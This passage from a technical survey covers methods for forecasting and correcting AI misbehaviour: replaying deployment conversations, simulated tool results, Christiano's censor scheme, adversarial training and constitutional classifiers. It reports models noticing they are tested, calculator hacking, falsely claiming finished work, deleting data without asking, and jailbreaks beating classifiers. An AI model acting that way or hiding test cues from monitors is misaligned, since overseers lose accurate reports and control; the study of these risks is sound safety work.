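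Real and simulated conversations were therefore very similar by this measure, but not identical. With over 200,000 conversations of each kind, the gap of 0.26 percentage points is about four times its standard error. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, or roughly 54 and 21 cases. The comparison was also easy for the simulation because GPT-5.2 was replying to prefixes from its own deployment, while a simulation of a new model would use prefixes from an older model's deployment.

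### Simulating the results of tools

Text-only conversations are relatively simple to replay. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on the state of other computers at that moment. Rebuilding that state exactly is often infeasible. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the damage the evaluation is meant to predict.

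Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to write the result that each tool would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could draw on four kinds of information:

- the original conversation, so that an identical command gets the same result as before, including any temporary failure
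- a copy of the code from the time of the task, in which it could run commands that did not need a network
- a database of tool results from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

For the second realism test, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. Without the four aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. Each aid helped on its own, and all four together raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Over eight rounds, AI agents alternated between improving the simulator's prompt and the judge's prompt, much as in the game between synthesizer and distinguisher.

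### Why 50% does not prove a match

Simulated endings can win about half the time even if they differ greatly from the real ones, as three simple examples show.

Suppose 1% of simulated endings contain an absurd error that the judge always notices, and the rest are indistinguishable from real ones. The simulated ending then wins half of the other 99% of comparisons, or 49.5%, which is the figure in the study. If the errors all occur when an agent is about to delete files, the simulation could be useless for the most dangerous tasks.

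Or suppose the judge always picks the simulated ending in tasks that use a network and the real one in all other tasks. If the two kinds of task are equally common, the simulation scores 50%, even though anyone who knew the pattern could tell every simulated ending from the real one.

Finally, another model may be able to detect a difference that this judge cannot, as Christiano feared would happen with a distinguisher weaker than the actor. Later results suggest that the problem is real. For its GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and simulated endings won 42% of the time. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the figure was 42.6% with the same judge. The drop from 49.5% may not be due to the judge alone, because the tasks and the simulated models also changed.

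The Astra results also show that the tested model may react to a simulation in ways a judge's score does not capture. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so part of Astra's gap with it may reflect differences between models. OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative, and it found almost identical rates in real and simulated traffic for a broader category, reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored.

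An imperfect simulation can still be good enough to compare two models. On 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed evaluation awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer of these flags. The simulation had also predicted that Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its own staff used Sol. However, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the simulation had changed too much since then.

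### Using rebuilt inputs for training

A prefix would also make a good training input once it had a label, which could be a reply that the overseer writes or approves, or a score for the model's own reply. Training on prefixes would expose a model to ordinary requests that nobody would think to invent. This training could also begin before the new model's release, whereas counterfactual oversight has to wait until that model is deployed.

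Old prefixes can also reveal new failures. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have detected it before release from GPT-5.1's replies to older conversations. The developers could then have labelled those replies as wrong and trained against the behaviour. But the same method would have worked badly for GPT-5.4, because the simulated environment was unrealistic and produced too few examples to correct. At the real rate, 100,000 prefixes would produce about 35 examples of calculator hacking, while the simulated environment produced about two.

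Some features of the data that do little harm in an evaluation could cause problems in training. OpenAI removed names and other identifying details from both the real and the simulated conversations, so the detector could not have used their absence to separate the two. But real users' messages do contain names, and a model trained only on messages without them could learn to behave differently when they are present. The study also left out every conversation with an attached file, so a model trained only on its prefixes would get no practice with attachments.

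Old prefixes cause further problems. A question about current interest rates needs a current answer, so the overseer has to relabel old questions, and someone has to update any dates in the conversation. Christiano wanted the synthesizer to make this modification, but Deployment Simulation does not attempt it. The earlier replies in each prefix also come from the old model, and the user's later messages respond to them. If the new model would have led the conversation somewhere else, its training data will not include the situations it creates. DAgger addresses this weakness by letting the learner take control.

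Finally, developers cannot use the same conversations to train a model and then to forecast its behaviour, because the model would do better on conversations it had already seen. They would have to reserve some for testing, preferably from different users and later dates. Using the same graders for both purposes is also risky. One grader counts a false statement as fabricated only if the model's reasoning indicates that the model knows it is false. A model penalized by this grader during training could improve its score by no longer writing down its doubts, and both the training and the forecast would then miss the deception.

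So far, OpenAI describes using the simulations more indirectly during development, to find gaps in its other tests and decide on remedies.

### Replaying old public conversations

Normally, only the company that runs a chatbot has its recent conversations. To see what outsiders could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with prefixes from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their anonymized chats published.

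Simulations using 100,000 much older conversations from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for deception and similar categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

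*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat prefixes produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to real use, though no earlier model was known to do it.

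The predictions were much worse for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Sheahan and Carroll elsewhere give an average error of only about 3.6 times for a group of eight categories that includes these six, so the 37 probably reflects a few extreme misses. The predictions were probably weak here because WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Developers who trained a coding agent on such data would have the same gap in coverage.

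### New capabilities and rare events

Old prefixes contain only what people asked of old models. If a new model can make purchases or manage a calendar and its predecessor could not, few earlier conversations will include such requests, and none will show how people phrase them once they know the feature exists. Williams and colleagues list new tools, new applications, world events and seasons among the reasons that requests change. They warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. The error from using older prefixes was small across successive versions of one chat product, but the changes Christiano worried about could be much larger.

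A simulation can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. An audit also has to recognize a new failure when it appears. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers concluded that any such kind must occur in less than about 0.003% of replies. This assumes that the audit never misses a kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The main evidence for this assumption is that the audit of GPT-5.1 would have caught calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

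Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from prefixes where failures seem likely, then correcting the estimated rates for the uneven sampling. This would make better use of a limited number of simulated conversations. This sampling method cannot find failures that no old prefix would elicit, so they recommend separate tests for rare and severe risks.

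## Hiding the details that cannot be generated

A synthesizer can't forge a digital signature or report tomorrow's news, so a good distinguisher will recognize any real input that contains details like these. In the fourth stage of Christiano's scheme, another model, the censor, hides them from the actor. On Arbital, he calls this an ad hoc way to make the synthesizer's task easier. He describes the third stage, which introduced the synthesizer, as his last principled proposal.

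### Blanking bits

Each input is a string of bits, and the censor can hide any bit of a deployment input by replacing it with an asterisk. Its penalty is the number of bits it hides, but it must hide enough for the distinguisher to give the input at least a 1% probability of coming from training, the same threshold as before. An input with a telltale detail, which the earlier system would have refused, now reaches the actor with that detail hidden. The synthesizer can also use asterisks in its own inputs, because otherwise an asterisk would show that an input was real.

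Christiano's example is a message that the pope publishes every morning, with the day's date and a cryptographic signature. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. The scheme handles the message as follows:

1. In the morning, the synthesizer takes an earlier message and changes the date. It can't sign the altered message, so it replaces part of the signature with asterisks.
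2. The overseer labels this message, and the actor trains on it.
3. The real message arrives with a valid signature. No training message with that date had one, so the distinguisher is almost certain that the message comes from deployment.
4. The censor blanks part of the signature. Nobody can now check the rest, and the message looks like the synthesized one.

Blanking only a few bits would not work, because the distinguisher could try every way of filling them in. With 200 bits missing, there are about 10^60 ways, which is too many to try. If messages with a blanked signature make up 1% of deployment inputs and 0.1% of training inputs, an ideal distinguisher gives each such message a 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 9% probability of coming from training, so the system accepts them.

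Censoring also redefines the correct output for a real message as whatever the overseer recommends for a censored message like it. Such messages occur in training, so the definition no longer depends on what the overseer would recommend if something improbable happened. Christiano thought that, if the scheme worked, it would cleanly define the intended behaviour even for inputs whose details nobody could anticipate. However, the overseer has to answer without the hidden detail, and the earlier bound of 99 times the training error limits only how often the actor departs from that less informed answer. The censor also has no incentive to hide more than the threshold requires, so its outputs may often be close to 99 times as common in deployment as in training, where the bound is weakest.

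The number of bits removed is a poor measure of what the actor loses. The word "not" in a contract is 24 bits in a standard encoding, while a photograph of a wall calendar may be millions. Christiano called the removal of individual bits "pretty brittle".

### Summaries instead of blanks

In the fifth stage, the censor can apply any program P to the input x, including a randomized one. The actor receives both P and the output P(x). The program might extract general features, or replace a long passage with a summary. For the pope's message, it could check the signature and replace it with the words "valid signature". The actor could then tell a genuine message from a hoax, which it couldn't do if the signature were simply blanked. The synthesizer can write "valid signature" on an invented message without the secret key.

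The number of hidden bits no longer makes sense as a penalty, because a one-sentence summary of ten pages may contain everything that matters. Christiano wanted the censor to leave each input as useful as possible for the task, and people have to judge how useful it is. They can't compare today's real inputs with their filtered versions, because nobody can give feedback on those inputs until the next morning. But the filtered inputs should resemble the morning's training inputs, so people can judge filtered inputs made by the synthesizer instead. They score each one from 0 to 1 for how little important information seems to be missing, and another model, the evaluator, learns to predict these scores. The censor then tries to produce versions with high predicted scores.

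Christiano doubted that people could give consistent scores, because there is no natural scale for deciding which input deserves 0.73. Someone who sees only the filtered version also may not know whether the missing part was critical. Christiano therefore preferred to show people two filtered versions of the same input and ask which is better. A person who sees "valid signature" in one version and a blank in the other knows what the second one lacks. The comparison doesn't help if both versions hide the same vital fact.

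This changes the task of every model except the actor:

| Model | With blanked bits | With general filters and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Censor | Hides as few bits as possible | Produces the version that people would prefer to its alternatives |
| Evaluator | Not used | Predicts which of two versions people would prefer |
| Synthesizer | Produces one filtered input | Produces two filtered versions of one invented input |
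| Distinguisher | Tells filtered training inputs from filtered deployment inputs | Tells the synthesizer's pairs from pairs made from a real input |

The censor must still meet the 1% requirement. Christiano called general filtering "completely outlandish given existing learning techniques", and thought the synthesizer's and censor's roles were extraordinarily complex even with comparisons. Language models can now summarize a document or remove names from it on request, so his assessment is partly out of date. He also worried that the censor might have to filter so aggressively that it destroyed information the actor needs.

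### Learning features that hide an input's origin

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed a method that hides an input's origin inside the network and leaves the input itself unchanged. Their network has three parts. A feature extractor turns the input into a list of numbers, a label predictor uses these features to predict the correct answer, and a domain classifier uses them to predict whether the input came from training or deployment. Each training step changes the feature extractor's parameters θ by

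−μ (∂L_label/∂θ − λ · ∂L_domain/∂θ)

where μ is the step size, L_label and L_domain are the losses of the two predictors, and λ sets how strongly the method hides the origin. The minus sign before λ pushes the features towards making the domain classifier fail, while the domain classifier itself trains to succeed.

The method needs labels only for the training inputs. The table gives its accuracy on deployment images.

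| Training images | Deployment images | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial training | Training on labelled deployment images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | The same kind of digits over colour photographs | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Computer-generated numbers | Photographed house numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Photographed house numbers | Handwritten digits | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
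| Computer-generated road signs | Real road signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

It failed to improve on ordinary training, which had about 25% accuracy, when the training images were handwritten digits and the deployment images were house numbers. When the training and deployment data were Amazon reviews of different kinds of product, it beat an otherwise identical network in nine of twelve cases, but never by more than 2.2 percentage points.

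Christiano's scheme couldn't use this method directly, because the method needs unlabelled deployment inputs, and on the morning of day N there are none from that day yet. The method also doesn't have a human judge what information the features have lost. The network is penalized for discarding information only through the training labels, and so only when that information is useful for the training inputs.

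### Matched features with opposite answers

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) gives an example of how badly this can go wrong. Each input is a single number. Training inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 for those above −0.5. Deployment inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 for those below 1.5. The simple rule "label 1 if the input is between −0.5 and 1.5" gives the correct label for every input.

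Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to each training input and subtracts 1 from each deployment input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no distinguisher can separate them. Four inputs from each set show what happens to the labels:

| Feature | Training input | Correct label | Deployment input | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
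| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0 |

A classifier that sees only the feature can get all four training inputs right, but it will then get all four deployment inputs wrong. Its error rates on the training and deployment inputs always add up to 100%. In the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, the matching reduces the divergence to zero but raises λ, the lowest combined error of any classifier, from 0 to 1.

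*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that removing information to align two sets of inputs can add an error that developers can't observe without labelled deployment inputs.

Matching also fails when label frequencies differ between training and use. Suppose spam grows from 10% of mail in training to 50% in use. If matching gives the features the same distribution in both, a filter that uses them flags the same share of messages. A filter that makes no errors in training flags 10%, so in use it must misclassify at least 40% of all messages. Zhao and colleagues proved a more general but looser bound, which also covers imperfectly matched features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that match all the features at once "fundamentally flawed" in such cases. It instead matches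 the features of inputs that share a label.

The experimental evidence is less clear. When Zhao and colleagues applied domain-adversarial training to digits, accuracy on deployment images rose quickly at first and then slowly fell, while training accuracy kept rising. They attributed the fall to differences in label frequency. But Ganin and colleagues had seen a similar slight fall on photographs of office objects, and it was much larger when they switched off the domain classifier. Ordinary overfitting may therefore explain part of the decline.

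### When the hidden detail matters

Let x be the full input, z the version that remains after filtering, and y the correct answer. Hiding costs nothing if, for every deployment input,

P(y | x) = P(y | z)

The hidden detail must give the overseer no information about the answer beyond what the visible part provides. Suppose a system inspects photographs of parcels for damage, and one photograph shows a wall calendar. The date doesn't help determine whether the box is crushed. Hiding the date removes a cue that distinguishes training from deployment, and the actor can use everything it learned from older photographs.

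Suppose the system handles repair requests under a service contract that ended on 29 November. A request from the 28th and one from the 30th may be identical except for the date, but the system should approve the first and refuse the second. If 20% of requests arrive after the contract has ended and nothing else distinguishes them, an actor that can't see the date must get at least 20% of requests wrong. If all the training requests date from before the contract ended, the actor can handle every one correctly and still wrongly approve every late request.

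That last failure occurs when the labels come from people who saw the date, as in domain-adversarial training. In Christiano's scheme, the overseer labels the filtered request, knows that the date is missing, and can recommend asking for it. That answer is less useful but safer. A better filter would replace both dates with "the contract has expired" or "the contract is still in force". The synthesizer can produce either phrase, and the overseer has the information needed to decide.

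Developers may not know in advance which details matter. *The Memorization Problem* (2025), which concerns language models that may have memorized the events they are meant to forecast, warns that many tasks that look like simple extraction involve judgement. For example, knowing what happened later may change which of a report's risks seem important, though it doesn't change which company the report names.

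### Hiding names and dates from language models

Researchers in finance already use something close to Christiano's censor. When a language model makes forecasts from an old news story, its training data may include what happened to the company afterwards, which would make its forecasts look better than they are. To prevent this, the researchers hide the company's identity and the date.

A Universidad de Chile seminar abstract for a talk by William Mullins describes a method called entity neutering, in which one language model masks names and paraphrases the text until another can no longer identify the company. In over 500,000 financial news articles altered this way, models identified the company no more often than chance. For articles where the models failed to identify the company, the sentiment of the original and altered texts agreed more than 90% of the time, and both predicted stock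 returns about equally well.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found a larger loss of information in longer texts. They applied the same procedure to transcripts of company earnings calls, with up to three rounds of masking and paraphrasing. A model could still identify the company in 9.0% of the transcripts and the date in 2.8%. Replacing names and numbers with placeholders, without paraphrasing, left 66.9% of companies identifiable.

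They then asked GPT-4o-mini to estimate each company's risk of a credit downgrade in the next twelve months. The transcripts dated from after the model's training data ended, so the outcomes couldn't have been in that data. A one-standard-deviation increase in the estimate was associated with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade when the model was given the original text, and a 4.9-point higher chance when it was given the anonymized text. Most of the lost information was in numbers, dates and the names of people and companies. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company announcing 10,000 layoffs, which may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer and a good one at a profitable technology company, but the model can't tell the two cases apart when the name and number are hidden.

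GPT-4o-mini had no special training on anonymized transcripts, and an actor trained on filtered inputs might make better use of what remains. Wu and colleagues also found that estimates from anonymized transcripts were less reliable when they differed more from estimates from the original transcripts. Developers could use such differences to find inputs where a censor has removed something important, without waiting for labels. But they would have to run the actor on uncensored inputs, and its outputs may be unreliable because it has never trained on such inputs.

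*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) replaces identifying details with similar ones from another text. This avoids conspicuous blanks, but a swapped detail can mislead the actor, whereas a blank would only leave it uninformed.

### Hiding the signs of a test

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava et al., 2025) rewrites test prompts to look like real use. A language model wrote seven versions of each of 371 role-playing prompts, and the researchers kept the version that scored as most deployment-like on a probe, a simple classifier that reads another model's internal activity. Even with this selection, the share of prompts that the probe classified as deployment-like rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%.

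Deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average across six models, but the rewriting may have changed the task as well as the prompts' appearance. One original prompt tells the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague named Emily, and to answer a question about her. In the rewritten version, a user asks for advice on how to damage Emily's reputation. Refusing is a more natural response to the rewritten version, so the original label may no longer fit. Such changes of intent are hard to judge, and Xiong and colleagues checked all the rewrites for them by hand.

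The actor may still recognize an input's origin after the visible signs are removed. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a prompt came from a test or from deployment. After the prompts were rewritten, the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. But a probe trained on models' internal activity for the original prompts still separated the two kinds almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.98, where guessing would score 0.5. The probe may have responded partly to subject matter that the rewrites were meant to preserve.

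A distinguisher that used only the models' answers would have indicated that the rewriting had worked. Christiano requires the distinguisher to be as good as the actor at telling the two kinds of input apart, and developers could meet this requirement by letting it read the actor's internal activity. The censor would then have to hide more to reach the 1% threshold, and would be more likely to remove something the actor needs.

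## Aiming the generated inputs at likely failures

Even a synthesizer that perfectly imitates deployment inputs produces dangerous ones only as often as they occur in use, which may be too rarely for the actor to learn from them. In a postscript to his scheme on Arbital, Christiano proposed "adversarial synthesis", which also rewards the synthesizer for finding the actor's weak points.

### A second way to earn a reward

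This proposal rewards the synthesizer for producing an input that the distinguisher classifies as a deployment input, as before. It also rewards an input that the distinguisher rates as possibly from deployment if the current actor seems to handle it badly. This second option has a looser standard of realism, so an unusual input can still earn a reward if the actor is likely to fail on it.

Developers already give extra weight to examples that a model gets wrong, a practice called hard negative mining. This only works with examples they have, and adversarial synthesis would extend it to inputs that have never occurred. Christiano's examples of such inputs include an object on an important and unexplored boundary between two categories, and a situation where the right action depends on a user's unknown preferences. He wrote that if the method worked very well, it would guarantee reasonable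 behaviour on "all of the data that we can imagine". He thought the synthesizer's task would be very hard, but that the synthesizer wouldn't have to be much smarter than the actor, and that people could help it.

### Which failures are worth generating

A synthesizer rewarded for every error the actor makes could produce illegible scans, questions with no right answer, or tasks beyond any current system. The actor would fail on all of them and learn nothing. Christiano wanted hard cases that the actor could learn to handle. He also wanted them to be fairly realistic, or at least to have a high value when the probability of the situation is multiplied by the importance of the mistake.

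Suppose an actor misfiles one email in 1,000, at a cost of $1 each time, and wrongly deletes a customer's records once in 10 million decisions, at a cost of $1 million. The average cost per decision is a tenth of a cent for misfiling and ten cents for deletion. The synthesizer should therefore concentrate on deletions, even though they are 10,000 times rarer.

Christiano suggested several ways to recognize a useful failure. The simplest is to ask the overseer whether the actor seems able to do better. The overseer can compare two mistakes and say which is more serious or easier to fix, without having to score each one. This only works for mistakes the overseer can recognize.

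Another test is to train the actor on a few similar examples and see whether it improves quickly. If its error rate on new variations falls from 40% to 5%, the original input was worth generating. If the rate stays at 40%, the task may be too hard, or its labels may be inconsistent. Rapid improvement can be misleading, though, because the actor may have learned a superficial feature that all the generated examples share.

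Developers can also look for inputs on which the actor is uncertain or similar models disagree. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, told Filan that his team had asked people to label examples on which several classifiers disagreed. The classifiers learned more from each label, but the improvement was too small to include in the team's paper. Filan mentioned other researchers who had struggled to separate gaps in a model's knowledge from inherent uncertainty. Separating fixable failures from inputs that are merely hard is much the same problem. Searching for uncertainty also misses inputs on which the actor is confident but wrong.

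Ziegler described a more basic limit. An adversary that starts with the same knowledge as a classifier shouldn't be able to produce failures reliably, because a model that could tell which answers were wrong would be a better classifier. The adversary can still find areas where errors are likely and ask people to label examples from them, which provides the information that both models lacked.

### Oversampling a rare failure

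Suppose one deployment input in 100,000 is a request to delete records, and the actor deletes the wrong ones in 1% of these cases. The failure then occurs once in 10 million inputs. A random sample of 100,000 inputs has only a 1% chance of including it. If the synthesizer makes deletion requests 1,000 times as common as in deployment, 100,000 generated inputs should include about ten failures.

| | Share in deployment | Share of generated inputs | Weight | Expected failures in 100,000 generated inputs |
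|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion requests | 0.001% | 1% | 0.001 | 10 |
| Everything else | 99.999% | 99% | 1.01 | 0 |

The developers can train on this mix as it is, but they have to correct for the oversampling to find out how often the actor fails in use. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · Σ w(x) · f(x), where w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_synth(x)

Here n is the number of generated inputs, f(x) is 1 if the actor fails on x and 0 otherwise, and w(x) is the same importance weight that corrected the error rate for types A and B. Ten failures, each with a weight of 0.001, add up to 0.01, and dividing by 100,000 gives the true rate of one in 10 million.

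With only about ten failures, the estimate will typically be off by about a third. Reducing the typical error to 10% takes about 100 failures, and finding that many requires a million generated inputs or a billion randomly sampled ones.

The estimate also depends on knowing how much the synthesizer has oversampled each kind of input. If it made deletion requests only 100 times as common as in deployment, ten failures would imply a failure rate of one in a million, ten times as high. Developers could estimate the weights from the distinguisher's odds, but small errors in its probabilities can greatly change the result. An ideal distinguisher gives a deletion request a 0.1% probability of coming from deployment. If the distinguisher gives 1% instead, it is off by less than a percentage point, but the estimated failure rate is about ten times too high.

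When the synthesizer doesn't target some of the failures, the estimated failure rate can be right on average but almost never close to the true rate. Suppose the actor also fails once in 10 million inputs on ordinary requests, so that the true total is two in 10 million. In about 99% of samples of 100,000 inputs, no ordinary failure appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining 1%, a single ordinary failure with a weight of 1.01 raises the estimate to about 50 times the true rate.

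### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested adversarial training, which means searching for a model's failures and training on them. Christiano had proposed the project. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. These injuries stood in for catastrophic actions by a future AI system.

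The team first trained the classifier on passages from existing stories with machine-written continuations. They then added three collections of human-labelled examples that had fooled earlier versions of the classifier.

| Source of training data | Examples | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction with generated continuations | 166,210 | 10% |
| Examples that contractors wrote to fool the classifier | 1,492 | 46% |
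| Paraphrases of these by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Injurious passages that contractors rewrote with software assistance | 4,904 | 62% |

Each time the team added a collection of examples, it removed the same number of ordinary ones, so that the amount of data would not cause differences between classifiers.

The classifier had to be strict without making the stories worse. People compared filtered and unfiltered continuations, and the team chose the strictest threshold at which people still preferred the filtered ones at least 48% of the time, allowing for sampling error. A score of 50% would mean no loss of quality. The resulting classifiers rejected any continuation with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.2%. They rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but the generator could try again, and the quality score stayed above 49%. Ziegler expected a strict filter to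 reduce quality more in tasks with fewer good answers.

Ziegler and colleagues measured reliability in two ways. First, they tested the classifiers on about 100,000 new, randomly drawn passages. Every classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious ones. Adversarial training made no measurable difference, but the sample was too small to show a modest one, since two misses are compatible with any miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Second, they timed contractors as they looked for new failures. The average time rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 for the final one when contractors used the software, and from 20 minutes to 44 when they didn't.

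Redwood also had to correct for uneven sampling. When a passage tends to lead to injuries, the generator may need 20 attempts before the classifier accepts one, so the classifier has more chances to make a mistake. Redwood therefore gave such passages more weight when estimating how often the whole system would fail. This weighting let it evaluate four classifiers with one set of labels.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* later called the first announcement too positive. A team member took about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious. The small model had not even learned its training examples very well. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified over 99% of a held-out set of the contractors' rewrites as harmless, though people had labelled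 two-thirds of them injurious.

Redwood Research suspected that much of the improvement came from telltale signs in the contractors' examples. The classifier may have learned to flag passages with those signs without getting better at recognizing injuries elsewhere. Christiano's proposal guards against this by giving the synthesizer no reward for a failure that the distinguisher recognizes as artificial. Redwood had considered accepting only examples that its generator might plausibly write, but decided that this would make the contractors' work too difficult. It later advised retraining the classifier much more often, so that recognizable examples would stop working and contractors would have to write more realistic ones.

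It also advised training on the worst failures. The contractors were told to make the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as an indirect reference to an injury the day before. The classifier was trained on few blatant failures and continued to make them. Christiano's weighting by importance would have rewarded contractors for finding blatant failures instead.

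### Classifiers trained on written rules

Redwood needed people to label every example because it had no program that could reliably recognize an injury. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reduced the need for human labels by starting from written rules. Their classifiers check requests to Anthropic's Claude models and the models' answers, and block any that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

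The rules, which they call a constitution, list both forbidden and permitted topics. Purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden, for example, while explaining high-school chemistry is permitted. The researchers built the training data in several steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests for every topic on the list, together with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes accidental refusals.
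3. Programs and language models translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary the examples.
4. A language model writes attempts to evade the safeguards, known as jailbreaks.
5. The researchers add harmless requests from contractors, and do not use real customer conversations for this purpose.

A generated request takes its label from the rule that produced it, so the label may be wrong if the generator strays from the rule. Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that each generated jailbreak gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model, because poor examples can make the classifier worse. This check has much the same purpose as Christiano's tests for a useful failure.

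An early version of the classifiers was hard to defeat but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field, and none succeeded. The researchers then greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller models. The improved system blocked 95% of synthetic jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers, though the 95% may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the thresholds using their own collection of jailbreaks. The system increased refusals in 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance, and required 23.7% more computation.

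A companion post, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a public test in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to defeat the improved system. The system withstood these attempts for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had gotten answers to all eight of the test's questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The need for permitted topics shows that the synthesizer should target false alarms as well as missed dangers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) targets false alarms by generating harmless examples that share a harmful request's subject and vocabulary but have a legitimate purpose, such as journalism or helping victims.

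*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor that reads each answer together with the request. To save compute, a probe of Claude's internal activity screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate language model. Google DeepMind also studied this two-stage design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The table compares four versions. A bypass is serious if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

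| System | Relative computing cost | Serious bypasses found | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is clear, but the evidence for greater security is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in over 1,700 hours. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, or 500 in every million requests. Compared with the first system in the table, they fell by about a third.

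Cunningham and colleagues suggest making the training data more like real traffic and generating examples that show exactly where the boundary lies. These suggestions correspond closely to the two ways of earning a reward in adversarial synthesis.

### Describing inputs that nobody can produce

All these methods need an actual input on which the model fails. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops Christiano's proposal for cases where nobody can produce one. The adversary supplies only a description, called a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains X". An overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description, and training penalizes the model if so. Unacceptable behavior might include deceiving the overseer, but it doesn't include honest mistakes.

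For this to work, the model must be able to behave acceptably under every permitted description without much difficulty, and the adversary must be able to find a bad case easily if one exists. Christiano excluded descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which assume the failure they are meant to find. The post instead proposes to weight each description by how likely it is to apply in use:

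P(an input fits the description) × P(unacceptable behaviour | the input fits it)

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain kind of input will ever arrive, and wants the chance that it arrives and the model behaves unacceptably to be below 0.1%. The overseer must then be more than 90% confident that the model would behave acceptably on that input.

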